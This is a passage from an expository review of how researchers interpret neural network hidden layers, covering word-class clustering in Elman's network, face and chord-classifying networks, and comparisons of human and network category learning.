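The network had no information about meaning, so these groups had to come from word order. In the templates, a human noun can come before "eat", "see" or "smash", while an inanimate noun can come only before a verb such as "move" or "break". If the same words can follow two nouns, the nouns can share a hidden pattern without making the predictions worse, as Christopher and Penelope could in the family-tree network.

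The word order, in turn, came from categories that Elman had written into the program. The experiment shows that a network can recover human categories from their effects on a sequence, but this network had little chance of finding very different ones, because the program's sentences allowed far fewer groupings than natural text does.

The interpretation of the tree also depends heavily on the analyst's labels. Elman calls one group, which includes "dragon" and "monster", large animals, but his program contained no information about size. The group corresponds to a category that the program listed as aggressive nouns, which smash things and eat people. "Things that eat people" would describe it just as well. Elman notes that the network has no access to the content of its categories, and quotes a colleague who compared its task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

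### Groups that need no learning

Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh set of sentences and ran them through the network without any more training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. He compares this to the way people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. The network had learned nothing about the input unit for "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words around it. A word's average can therefore reflect its context more than anything the network has learned about the word itself.

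Tony Plate had warned Elman that words of the same class could have similar average hidden activity even without learning, because hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words. Elman responded by clustering all 27,000-plus individual patterns. No occurrence of any word ended up in another word's branch.

This check rules out the possibility that averaging hides occurrences that belong in other groups, but it is less useful for deciding whether learning produced the noun and verb groups. Even in an untrained network, a word's one-hot input would tend to keep its occurrences together, and the contexts would still differ between classes. A better control is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network, or on one with scrambled weights, as Allen did.

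Another control is to cluster the training data without a network. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, retrained Elman's network and obtained less accurate predictions and a worse tree that separated nouns and verbs poorly. They suggest that their one-hot inputs were responsible, but Elman's inputs were also one-hot.

Averaging hidden activity by the next word instead of the current word greatly improved the tree. Nouns then separated well from verbs, and different kinds of noun from one another. This makes sense for a network trained to predict, since its hidden layer has to encode the prediction. Grouping words by how much each one changed the hidden activity also worked well.

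Chater and Conkey then calculated how often each word followed each other word and clustered those figures directly. The resulting tree closely resembled the network's tree when they averaged hidden activity by current word. Their other two measures had similar counterparts in the data. The network had to learn these statistics to predict, but if the data alone give the same tree, the hidden layer has not added a new way of dividing up the words. The groups worth explaining are those that appear in the trained network but not in the data or an untrained network.

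### Faces without nameable parts

Besides clustering a layer's activity by distance, an analyst can test whether a particular property can be read from the whole layer. Cottrell and Metcalfe did this in *EMPATH* with photographs of faces. They had ten women and ten men act out eight emotions, which gave 160 images of 64 by 64 pixels. They then trained a network, without names or other labels, to copy each image from 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs through only 40 hidden units.

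They then trained a second network, with no hidden layer, to identify the person and their sex from those 40 activities. It got 99% of the identities right, mistaking one image of a woman for another woman, and every sex right. Emotion was harder to identify, and the network for that task did better with its own hidden layer.

No hidden unit detected noses or measured the distance between the eyes. Cottrell and Metcalfe use the word "holon" for a unit that responds to a whole object rather than a part of it. However, the weights of individual units looked like random noise. The ghostly whole faces in their paper appeared only when they found the directions in which the hidden activity varied most and converted those directions back into images.

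The perfect score for sex is weaker evidence than it seems. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 people into two groups of ten, and only one separates the women from the men. An output unit with 40 inputs can split 20 points in any way, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. If each person's eight images produced similar hidden activity, the second network could probably have learned almost any of those divisions. One control would be to train it on arbitrary groups of people and see whether it did worse.

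The other control is to test new faces. Fleming and Cottrell (1990), in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*, had tried a similar network on 64 face images of 11 people and 13 images of other things. It recognized new images of familiar people and sorted unfamiliar images into faces and non-faces. Arbitrary labels could not carry over to unfamiliar images, so the hidden layer must have preserved something that faces have in common.

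### How training on a category moves its members together

People tend to see two shades of yellow as more alike than a yellow and a green, even when the physical difference is the same. Psychologists call this categorical perception. In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) looked for a similar effect in hidden layers. Their method includes the "before" measurement that the NETtalk tree lacks.

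They first trained networks to copy eight "lines" of different lengths from input to output, and measured the distance between the hidden patterns for each of the 28 pairs of lines. They then added one output unit, which had to put lines 1 to 4 in one category and lines 5 to 8 in the other, and trained the networks further. Almost without exception, the 12 distances within a category shrank and the 16 distances between categories grew.

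This happened with six ways of coding the lines. In one of them, a one-hot code, all pairs of lines were equally far apart before the networks learned the categories. Line 4 was no closer to line 3 than to line 5, so the grouping must have come from the category labels.

Harnad and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Too few hidden units.** The effect persisted with 12 hidden units, more than the number of inputs.
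- **Overtraining.** It was already present, though smaller, when they stopped training as soon as the networks could separate the categories.
- **Reusing the same network.** When they compared separate sets of networks, the effect was much weaker and did not occur with every input code.
- **Memorising particular lines.** Lines left out of the category training moved in the right direction too, but only when the input code made neighbouring lines overlap.

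They attribute the effect partly to the limited range of the hidden units. Learning to copy spreads the lines towards the corners of the available space, so the network has to move some of them closer together to separate the categories.

Training a network on human categories can therefore create clusters that match them, however arbitrary the categories are. For example, it is unsurprising if a network trained to label pictures as dogs or cats separates the two in its hidden layer. Clusters are more informative when the category was not a training target, as with Elman's nouns and verbs.

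### What a tree leaves out and what it adds

A tree can't show two equally important groupings that cut across each other. For example, the hidden patterns for a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle might lie at the corners of a rectangle, with colour varying along the slightly longer side and shape along the other. The tree would then split red from blue and make shape a subdivision of each colour, even though one direction separates squares from circles for both colours.

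*Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks* (Wiles, 1993) describes a network with this kind of code that learned about scenes containing pairs of coloured shapes. The network represented each scene where a region for its colours overlapped with a region for its shapes. Wiles found this using canonical discriminant analysis, which computes the directions that best separate groups the analyst has named in advance. The method can reveal groupings that cut across one another, but only if the analyst thinks to test for them.

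Wiles also trained a network with six hidden units to copy three independent properties, each with 14 possible values. The network used a separate pair of hidden units for each property. A tree of all the combinations would have obscured this simple arrangement.

Linguistic groupings often cut across one another. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, points out that "window" is a noun in both "the boy broke the window" and "the window broke", but the subject only in the second. A tree built from each word's average hidden-layer activity can't show this difference because it gives "window" a single position.

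A tree can also contain distinctions that the task doesn't require. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on strings of letters from a small artificial grammar. The grammar is a set of nodes joined by arrows labelled with letters, and every string follows a path along the arrows. The letters that can come next depend only on the current node, not on the path taken to reach it.

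The hidden patterns clustered by node, as the task requires, but each cluster also split by the path leading to the node. Strings ending in "VV" and "PS", for example, formed separate groups at the same node. In a follow-up, McClelland and colleagues found that the patterns matched the nodes when the network had as few hidden units as possible, but a network could recognize the grammar perfectly without such a match. So a network may form clear clusters that the task does not require, and may succeed without the clusters an analyst expects.

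Errors are one test of whether a grouping affects behaviour. Rosenberg reasoned that if two sounds have similar hidden patterns, his network should confuse them more often. It tended to confuse vowels with other vowels, especially those made with the tongue in a similar position. But he had few errors to analyse, and the correlations with tongue position and height narrowly missed statistical significance. Similar spelling could also have caused both the similar hidden patterns and the errors.

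An intervention like the one Lampinen and colleagues used would be more direct. If the network uses the grouping, adding the average difference in hidden activity between consonants and vowels to a vowel's hidden activity should turn the output into a consonant. A random change of the same size could serve as a control. Sejnowski and Rosenberg altered NETtalk only by adding random amounts to all its weights. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, and larger ones made its pronunciation gradually worse. Such damage can't show whether the output depends on the separation of vowels from consonants.

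## Small networks and people learning the same categories

A cluster tree of hidden unit activity shows how a network groups its inputs, but an analyst still has to judge whether people would group them the same way. A more direct test is to teach people and a network the same categories, then compare how fast they learn and how they sort new items.

### Eight patterns that fit many rules

In *Constraints on Adaptive Networks for Modeling Human Generalization*, Pavel, Gluck and Henkle (1988) asked 78 people to make medical diagnoses. Each case had or lacked each of four symptoms, which makes 16 possible patterns. People learned eight of these by choosing category A or B and then getting feedback. Training ended after 32 correct answers in a row, or once each pattern had appeared 32 times. Half of them, 39, got 32 correct in a row. Everyone then classified all 16 patterns.

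In the table, 1 means that a symptom is present. Each new pattern differs from the training pattern beside it only in the fourth symptom:

| Training pattern | Category | New pattern | Category by the last two symptoms | Category by the first three symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 1110 | B | A |
| 1100 | A | 1101 | B | A |
| 0111 | A | 0110 | B | A |
| 1000 | A | 1001 | B | A |
| 0010 | B | 0011 | A | B |
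| 0001 | B | 0000 | A | B |
| 1010 | B | 1011 | A | B |
| 0101 | B | 0100 | A | B |

One rule that fits the training patterns is an exclusive-or on the last two symptoms, which gives B if exactly one of them is present and A otherwise. Another rule ignores the fourth symptom. It gives A if the first two symptoms are both present and B if both are absent. If only one of them is present, it gives A when the third symptom matches the second and B otherwise. The two rules agree on all eight training patterns and disagree on all eight new ones, so the training patterns provide no basis for choosing between them. All 2⁸ = 256 ways to classify the new patterns are consistent with the training patterns.

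Of the 39 successful learners, 15 answered as the exclusive-or rule predicts, and the rest varied considerably. Pavel and colleagues wanted to know whether the smallest network that can do the task would show the same preferences. It has two hidden units, which they treated as on-off switches. They computed every possible solution instead of training the network, and counted two solutions as different if any hidden unit responded differently to any training pattern. The 18 solutions classified the new patterns in eight different ways.

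Only three of the networks' eight solutions also occurred among people. Pavel and colleagues write that about this much overlap would be expected by chance if human and network solutions were unrelated, and they conclude that the smallest network is a poor model of people.

That conclusion may be too strong. Because 15 people gave the same answers, the 39 successful learners produced at most 25 different classifications of the new patterns. If all 256 possible classifications were equally likely, the expected overlap with the networks' eight would be less than one, but people and networks shared three. The most popular human solution, exclusive-or, must be among those three because two hidden units are enough to compute it. If we count people instead of solutions, the overlap is at least 15 out of 39.

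Still, a network that can reach the popular solution won't necessarily reach it most often. When Pavel and colleagues gave all 18 solutions equal weight, the average answers looked quite unlike people's. But equal weighting is a guess, since training may produce some solutions more often than others.

People's early answers help explain which rules they ended up with. Either of the first two symptoms alone classifies six of the eight training patterns correctly, so it makes a tempting rule. Early on, people who did not end up with exclusive-or did better than those who did on some patterns, such as 0001, and worse on others, such as 1000, as they would if they had begun by relying on the second symptom. Those who never reached the criterion were systematically applying wrong rules rather than guessing.

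Pavel and colleagues therefore looked for starting weights that would lead a network to a particular person's solution. They trained the network on that person's final answers to all 16 patterns, trained it back towards the person's first answers, and then let it learn the task again. It often returned to the person's solution. This shows the starting weights can determine which rule a network learns, but the weights may have kept traces of the person's answers to the new patterns, left by the first round of training.

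### One dimension or two

Other experiments compare how hard different categories are to learn. In a filtration task, only one dimension matters, as when all red mushrooms are poisonous. In a condensation task, the learner has to combine two or more dimensions, as when a mushroom's size and colour together determine whether it is poisonous.

Kruschke (1991), in *Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization*, tested both with rectangles. A rectangle had one of four heights, and a vertical line inside it had one of four positions. He used eight of the 16 combinations, which form an octagon when plotted by height and position. Numbering the heights from shortest to tallest and the positions from left to right gives these categories:

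| Height | Line position | Filtration by height | Condensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | A |
| 1 | 3 | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | A | B |
| 3 | 1 | B | A |
| 3 | 4 | B | B |
| 4 | 2 | B | B |
| 4 | 3 | B | B |

The two tasks differ on only two rectangles. In the condensation task, the category boundary runs diagonally across the plot. One category contains short rectangles with the line on the left, and the other contains tall rectangles with the line on the right.

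Kruschke tested 160 people in four groups of 40. Two groups had a filtration task, by height or by line position, and two had a condensation task, one for each diagonal. All saw the same sequence of 64 rectangles, and only the category labels differed. People learned the filtration tasks much faster, and some made almost no errors after the first two or three rectangles.

He then fitted a standard backpropagation network to these learning curves. It had two inputs (height and position), eight hidden units and two outputs, and he averaged the results over 200 random starts. Even at its best fit, with five adjustable settings, the network learned all four tasks at about the same speed, close to the human average.

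A hidden unit switches on at a straight boundary whose angle depends on the ratio of its weights for height and position. An upright boundary needs a weight near zero on one input, and a diagonal boundary needs two weights of similar size. Random starting weights favour neither. Turning the octagon by 45 degrees also leaves it almost unchanged, so the diagonal and upright tasks are practically the same for the network. People treat height and position as separate things, but this network does not favour those two directions over any others.

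### Attention weights

Kruschke's remedy was a different network called ALCOVE, which Kruschke describes in *ALCOVE*. It has one hidden unit for each training item, and the unit's activity measures how similar the current item is to that one. With two dimensions, the activity is

exp(−*c*(α₁|*h*₁ − *x*₁| + α₂|*h*₂ − *x*₂|))

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the stored item's values, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the current item's values, and *c* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The attention weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each dimension counts. ALCOVE learns both these weights and the weights from the hidden units to the categories by gradient descent.

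When *c* and both attention weights are 1, two rectangles of the same height whose lines are three steps apart have a similarity of e⁻³, or 0.05. If the attention weight for position drops to 0.1, their similarity rises to 0.74. This helps a lot in the task where only height matters, because what ALCOVE learns about one rectangle now carries over to others of similar height. In the condensation task, ALCOVE needs both dimensions. It has no attention weight for a diagonal, so it can't stretch or shrink the space in that direction.

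ALCOVE reproduced the human advantage for filtration. The typical gap between its predicted response probabilities and people's was 0.116, compared with 0.152 for backpropagation, even though ALCOVE had one fewer adjustable setting. It also learned the position task faster than the height task, as people did. Kruschke admits that it doesn't explain why some people were right almost from the start. He suspects they were guessing and testing rules, which no method that learns in small steps would reproduce.

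ALCOVE fits better, but its hidden units don't learn what to respond to, since each one is fixed to a training item. Kruschke writes that ALCOVE is not meant to discover new hidden representations. The dimensions aren't learned either. He calculated them from similarity ratings by 50 people, so the input already reflected how people divide up rectangles.

Tijsseling and Gluck (2002), in *A connectionist approach to processing dimensional interaction*, used images as input instead. They passed the images through Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a certain size and angle much as some cells in the visual cortex do, and fed the results to a backpropagation network. They were interested in the difference between what psychologists call separable and integral dimensions. A square's size and brightness are separable, because people can easily judge its size while ignoring its brightness.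 The brightness and saturation of a colour are integral, because people see a change in either as a change in the colour as a whole.

The network processed the two kinds of pair somewhat differently, and the filters alone produced most of the difference. But it could not give more weight to one separable dimension, and it matched people on filtration and condensation tasks only after Tijsseling and Gluck added an attention mechanism.

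Choi, McDaniel and Busemeyer (1993), in *Incorporating prior biases in network models of conceptual rule learning*, tested network models on data from people learning logical rules. People found "both features" the easiest rule and "both or neither" the hardest. Neither backpropagation nor the original ALCOVE, despite its attention mechanism, fitted the data. ALCOVE did fit once Choi and colleagues built people's prior biases into its weights.

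### Do depth or realistic images restore the human order?

Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, argue that backpropagation can show the human preference without built-in attention. They suggest two ways to get it, more hidden layers and richer stimuli. These are their results:

| Learner | Rectangles | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | Filtration faster | Filtration faster |
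| Network with one hidden layer | Same speed | Filtration faster |
| Deeper network | Filtration faster | Filtration faster |

The human groups were small. The rectangle task had 11 people in the filtration group and 9 in the condensation group, and the face task had 16 and 15. Hanson and colleagues excluded two people from the rectangle task and four from the face task for poor learning. The rectangle counts are slightly inconsistent, since they report 20 people both before and after the exclusions. The direction of the result is still believable because it matches Kruschke's much larger experiment.

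The paper describes the deeper network as having three hidden layers, but the version used for the rectangles had only two, of eight and three units. This version needed 2,000 presentations, while the network with one hidden layer got 50. Both networks stayed near chance for a long time before improving, whereas people improved from the first trials.

The rectangle result has a more serious problem. The networks had eight input units, four for the heights and four for the line positions. If each rectangle turns on one unit in each set, as the description suggests, filtration and condensation are the same task with the input units rearranged. Swapping the unit for height 2 with the unit for position 1, and the unit for height 3 with the unit for position 4, turns the filtration categories into exactly the condensation categories. For example, the rectangle with height 2 and position 4 then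 activates the units that used to stand for height 3 and position 1.

Nothing in a fully connected network with random starting weights distinguishes one input unit from another, so it should learn the two tasks equally fast on average, however many layers it has. Hanson and colleagues averaged only ten runs of each network, so the difference they found may be due to chance, or to the input code or the training. Several hundred runs would show whether it was chance.

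If the network receives height and position as two numbers, adding layers would hardly make a difference, because the first hidden layer can undo the 45-degree rotation and pass the same activity to the layers above. Something else, such as the input code or a penalty on the weights, has to make one direction special.

The face result doesn't have this problem, but it may not be about attention. Hanson and colleagues generated two families of computer-drawn faces, each by randomly varying one original face, and used ten faces from each. In the filtration task, each family was a category. In the condensation task, both categories mixed faces from the two families. Another group of students rated how similar the faces were. For filtration, the average correlation was 0.89 within categories and 0.32 between them. For condensation, it was 0.65 within categories and 0.42 between them.

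The condensation categories overlapped more, so almost any learner that relies on similarity would find them harder. Unlike the rectangles, the filtration task also has no single obvious dimension to attend to while ignoring the others. A useful control would be a method with no hidden layer and no attention, such as giving each face the category of the most similar face already seen. If that method also did worse on the mixed families, the result would be little evidence about attention.

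The shapes of the learning curves provide some extra evidence. For people learning the face families, an S-shaped curve explained 93% of the variation in accuracy over time, while a curve that rises fastest at the start explained 84%. For people sorting rectangles by one dimension, the curve that rises fastest at the start fitted better (96% against 92%). When the networks learned the face families, the S-shaped curve fitted the deeper network slightly better, and the other curve fitted the network with one hidden layer slightly better. But both curves explained over 98% of the variation for each network, so curve shape barely distinguishes the two networks.

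Hanson and colleagues also printed the weights of some hidden units as images. In both networks, the first layer gave varied weights to parts of the face such as the eyes, mouth and forehead. In the deeper network's third layer, they saw what looked like a typical face for each category. They showed this only for the task in which each category was a family built around one original face, so an average face summarizes it well.

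This is a weaker defence of backpropagation than it seems. A condensation task can be harder for a plain network to learn if the images make its categories harder to separate. But that doesn't show that the network will single out height when the stimuli vary in both height and position, unless something in its input or design favours height.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the best-known comparison of category difficulty in 1961. Their eight objects vary in three features, such as shape, colour and size, with two options for each. There are 35 ways to divide the objects into two groups of four, but only six types of division if we ignore which feature has which role and which option is which.

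Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the experiment because the original had only six participants. They tested 120 people on two types each, so 40 people learned each type. Everyone continued until they got 32 objects in a row right or had seen 400. The table gives the average number of errors, calculated from the published error rates, and how many of the eight objects a person could classify correctly from each feature alone:

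| Type | How the categories work | Correct from each feature alone | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature decides | 8, 4, 4 | 4 |
| II | Exclusive-or on two features | 4, 4, 4 | 13 |
| III | A one-feature rule with exceptions | 6, 6, 4 | 24 |
| IV | The majority of three features decides | 6, 6, 6 | 26 |
| V | A one-feature rule with exceptions | 6, 4, 4 | 30 |
| VI | All three features matter equally | 4, 4, 4 | 57 |

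Types III, IV and V didn't differ reliably, but people found Type II clearly easier than any of them. This is surprising, because no single feature helps predict the Type II categories, while in Types III to V at least one feature alone classifies six objects correctly. Shepard and colleagues attributed the difference to attention, since people can ignore the third feature completely in Type II but need all three in Types III to V.

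A standard backpropagation network has a different order of difficulty from people. Kurtz (2005), in *The Divergent Autoencoder (DIVA) Account of Human Category Learning*, found that it learned Type IV about as fast as Type I and was much too slow on Type II. This is expected of a network that learns direct correlations between inputs and outputs first. Type IV can be solved by adding up the three features, without hidden units. Type II has no direct correlations, so the network has to form useful hidden units before its error can fall much. Kruschke (1993), in *Human Category Learning*, also criticises backpropagation for being too sensitive to whether a straight boundary can separate the categories.

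However, adults in this procedure are only one possible standard. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) reviews experiments with other learners and methods, and finds that Type II is usually harder than Types III to V, including for children and animals. A network that is slow on Type II may therefore be a bad model of an adult but a better model of a child. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares children with networks, similarly cautions against relying on overall accuracy, since "apparent similarities or differences hinge on which conditions are compared".

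### The human order without human categories inside

Kurtz showed that backpropagation can produce the adult order if the network is trained on a different task. His network, DIVA, has no attention weights and learns to copy an object's features from input to output through two hidden units. It has a separate set of output units for each category, and training adjusts only the set for the object's correct category. To classify an object, DIVA compares the two copies and chooses the category whose output units reproduced the object better.

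DIVA learned the six types in the same order as adults. Averaged over six random starts, it needed 566 passes through the objects for Type I, 847 for Type II, between 1,144 and 1,232 for Types III, IV and V, and 5,719 for Type VI.

Despite this human-like behaviour, the hidden units of one DIVA network that had learned Type II coded mainly the first feature and the irrelevant third, although the categories depended on the first and second. Two objects that differed only in the second feature always belonged to opposite categories, but their hidden patterns were almost identical. A probe of that hidden layer would therefore have found almost no information about the category.

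The network still gave the right answers because its output units separated the categories. The second feature always matches the first in one category and never does in the other. Each set of output units had learned the relationship for its own category, so the wrong set always got the second feature wrong. DIVA therefore learned the categories in the same order as people, even though no partition in its hidden layer corresponded to them. This makes similar learning speeds weak evidence for similar hidden codes.

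### Newer tests

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people the Type V categories using drawings of bugs that varied in body pattern, antennae and wings. One feature predicted the category of six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained 207 networks, each on the sequence of 240 trials that one person had seen. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 rectified linear units, small starting weights and random noise added to the hidden activity.

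People tended to learn the one-feature rule first. When exceptions were mixed in from the start, people classified the exceptions correctly only 44% of the time in the first block of trials, worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule to them. The order of training also mattered greatly. The table shows how many learners had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the final test:

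| Exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Became more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Equally common throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Became less common | 19.4% | 29.2% |

This similarity is impressive, especially as the networks learned in the same number of trials as people. Some of it comes from fitting, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate, the amount of noise and the rate of random answers to match average human accuracy. But the benefit of introducing exceptions gradually didn't depend on those choices, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise they tried.

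Their explanation is that as a network learns the simple rule, it compresses its hidden-layer code and loses the features that the rule doesn't need. Those features then produce almost no activity, so the gradients that could restore them are weak. Gradually adding exceptions helps the network expand the code again. Networks whose codes were more compressed at the start gained more from this. Rubruck and colleagues found that people also gained more if earlier training on a related task had encouraged them to rely on fewer features.

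However, Type V is a favourable test for backpropagation because one feature alone predicts the category fairly well, and both people and networks should learn to use it early. The same network might model adults much less well on Type II, where no single feature predicts the category.

Other recent work builds human-like biases into networks before training them on the task. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) first trains a network on many concepts generated from logical rules. The network then learns the six types in the same order of difficulty as adults, although with some settings Type II becomes harder than Type III. It did less well on the 1982 experiment from which Pavel and colleagues adapted their patterns, explaining 56% of the variation in people's final judgements, compared with 95% for the rule-based model it had learned from.

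*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) takes the practice tasks from a language model instead of from logic and reports human-like differences in difficulty across the six types. A later version, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), uses human data for only Types I to IV.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) tested how much such preparation matters. They used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each had 30 million weights. The network receives the labelled examples together with a new object and predicts how a person would classify the object. Its weights don't change during this process, so any learning about the categories happens in its activity.

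Lake and colleagues compared four models by the log-likelihood each assigned to human answers kept out of training, where values closer to zero are better. A network trained only on other people's answers did worst, at −5,925. A network trained only to imitate a Bayesian model, which starts with definite expectations about likely rules, scored −5,601, and the Bayesian model itself scored −5,554. A network that first imitated the Bayesian model and then learned from people's answers did best, at −5,261.

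The first network may have had too few human answers to learn from. Even so, its low score suggests that a large modern network doesn't easily learn people's preferences among rules from their answers alone. The best network did better than the Bayesian model, which suggests that people also have habits that the Bayesian model's rules leave out.

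## Networks trained on music, arithmetic and chess

Music theory, arithmetic and chess have exact rules, so researchers can check a network's answers without asking how people would sort the same items. This makes it easier to notice a partition that works well but nobody would have suggested. Some of the clearest examples come from small networks that learned to name chords.

### Twelve notes treated as four

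Western music divides the octave into 12 notes a semitone apart. Notes an octave apart share a name, so the names repeat in a cycle. If C is 0, C♯ is 1 and so on, the notes of a C major chord are 0, 4 and 7. A minor chord lowers the middle note to 3, and a diminished chord also lowers the top note to 6. An augmented chord is 0, 4 and 8. Moving a whole chord up or down doesn't change its type.

Dawson (2018), in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, asks whether an "alien" theory of music could give the same answers as the usual one. To find out, he trained networks on textbook problems and examined their hidden units. The chapter *Classifying Chords with Strange Circles* describes a network that learned to name the four types of three-note chord. It had 28 input units, which worked like piano keys, and four hidden units. The 144 training chords covered every type on every starting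 note, in three arrangements that moved the lower notes up an octave.

Dawson's hidden units replace the logistic function with e^(−π(*x* − µ)²), where *x* is a unit's total input, so a unit is on only when its total input is close to µ. In this network µ was 0, so a unit came on when the weights from a chord's notes roughly cancelled out.

After 576 passes through the chords, the weights had a regular pattern:

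| Hidden unit | Notes with roughly the same weight | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three semitones apart | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | Four semitones apart | 4 |
| 4 | Two semitones apart (counting only whether the weight is positive or negative) | 2 |

The weights to unit 2 divide the 12 notes into four groups. For example, A, C♯ and F all have the same weak negative weight, so replacing one with another makes almost no difference to the unit.

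It may seem that a network could not recognise chords after losing so much information. A little arithmetic shows that it could. Notes four semitones apart leave the same remainder when divided by 4, so we can replace each note with its remainder:

| Chord | Notes | Remainders | Remainders one semitone higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0, 4, 7 | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Minor | 0, 3, 7 | 0, 3, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
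| Diminished | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 3 |
| Augmented | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Dividing the note numbers of an augmented chord by 4 always gives three equal remainders, while a diminished chord gives three different ones. Major and minor chords each give two equal remainders and a single different one. The single remainder is one step below the pair in a major chord and one step above it in a minor chord, counting 3 as one step below 0. Moving the chord adds the same amount to every remainder, so these patterns stay the same. Raising a note by an octave adds 12, which doesn't change its remainder. These four classes of note are therefore enough to identify all four types of chord in any key and any arrangement. Remainders on division by 3, which match the classes in unit 1, would also be enough.

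This illustrates why the classes are useful, but the network adds up weights rather than computing remainders, and the weights within a class are only roughly equal. The weights do suggest how units 2 and 3 could detect diminished chords. In both units, notes six semitones apart have opposite weights of equal size. The outer notes of a diminished chord are six semitones apart, so their weights cancel, and the total is the weight of the middle note. If that weight is weak, the unit comes on. Notes with weak weights in unit 2 have strong ones in unit 3 and vice versa, so each diminished chord should activate one unit or the other.

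### Strange groups of chords

For a later network, Dawson traced the hidden units chord by chord. It classified four-note chords into four types, using 12 input units and only three hidden units. One hidden unit merged notes three semitones apart. Its weight was −0.43 from A, C, D♯ and F♯, 0.33 from A♯, C♯, E and G, and 0.07 from B, D, F and G♯. Training had set its µ to −0.08. The unit's activity for some chords works out as follows:

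| Chord | Notes | Total of the four weights | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E major seventh | B, D♯, E, G♯ | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| C minor seventh | A♯, C, D♯, G | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| B minor seventh flat five | A, B, D, F | −0.22 | 0.94 |
| A♯ dominant seventh | A♯, D, F, G♯ | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The unit is highly active for 12 of the 48 different chords, including four of the 12 chords of each of the first three types and none of the dominant sevenths. So it sorts the notes into three unusual classes and also groups the chords in an unusual way. Its activity alone doesn't identify any type of chord. The network identifies the type from the pattern of activity across all three hidden units.

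Another hidden unit in the same network is harder to describe because its weights follow no musical interval. It is strongly active for four minor seventh flat five chords and about half active for four major sevenths, each of which differs from one of the first four by a semitone in a single note. Dawson worked out what this unit does by plotting the chords using only the other two hidden units, which can separate three of the chord types but mix up the major sevenths with other chords. The third unit moves a few chords just far enough for the output units to tell them apart. People can understand this partition, but only after working out which chords the other two units fail to separate.

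Dawson had expected hidden units to detect the intervals that define each type of chord. In *Strange Circles*, a 2015 draft for the book, he describes looking for such units in an earlier chord network and finding none. He noticed the classes only when he stopped studying the units' activities and looked at their weights.

However, musicians already know the repeated steps that produce these classes as interval cycles. Music students usually learn one, the circle of fifths, which moves up seven semitones at a time and passes through all 12 notes. They are much less likely to study the shorter cycles, which appear mainly in theories of music without a key, but the notes in those cycles form familiar sounds. Three notes spaced four semitones apart make an augmented chord, four notes spaced three apart a diminished seventh chord, and six notes spaced two apart a whole-tone scale.

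It is strange to treat all the notes in a cycle as the *same* note. Musicians treat notes an octave apart this way, but not C and E. Still, anyone who can count semitones can apply the rule once someone points it out. People "would not choose" these partitions in the sense that they can state them but don't normally use them.

The layer as a whole can also keep differences that one unit ignores. If one unit merges notes three semitones apart and another merges notes four semitones apart, the two together can distinguish all 12 notes. This is because each note, numbered from 0 to 11, has its own pair of remainders on division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 7 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3 and a remainder of 3 on division by 4.

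### Waves around the circle of notes

The groups of equal weights are part of a more general pattern. A wave that completes three cycles around the 12 notes repeats every four notes, so notes four semitones apart get the same value. A wave with four cycles gives notes three semitones apart the same value, and a wave with six cycles alternates between two values.

In *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*, Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020) compared hidden units' weights with waves of one to six cycles. They trained 20 networks to measure the interval between two notes, 20 to classify scales and 20 to classify three-note chords. The 60 networks had 240 hidden units in total. On average, a unit's weights correlated at 0.91 with the best-fitting wave and only 0.28 with the next best. A correlation of 0.91 means that a single wave accounts for about 83%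 of the variation in the weights.

Some of these waves do not merge notes. Dawson and colleagues print an interval network whose four hidden units have waves of one, three, five and six cycles. The five-cycle wave gives similar weights to notes a fifth apart, so it arranges them in the order of the circle of fifths. One network can therefore contain both the circle of fifths, which music students learn, and circles they seldom meet.

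The waves surprised Dawson and colleagues because nothing in the training procedure specifies them. The symmetry of the task probably explains much of why they appear. Moving every chord up a semitone leaves all the correct answers unchanged, and a wave keeps its shape as it moves around a circle. In the linear theory of learning, items arranged in a ring also produce waves.

Dawson used as few hidden units as possible, with bell-shaped activation functions, partly because such networks are easier to interpret. Dawson and colleagues left open whether logistic units would give the same result. *Simple Artificial Neural Networks can use Cantometrics to Assign Folk Songs* (Dawson, Frishkopf and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody tested the earlier music networks on examples held out of training, since the aim was to see what structure the networks found. So it is unclear whether these partitions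 would help a network identify chords it was not trained on. Researchers studying arithmetic have tested networks on held-out examples and have also intervened on the networks directly.

### Adding on a clock
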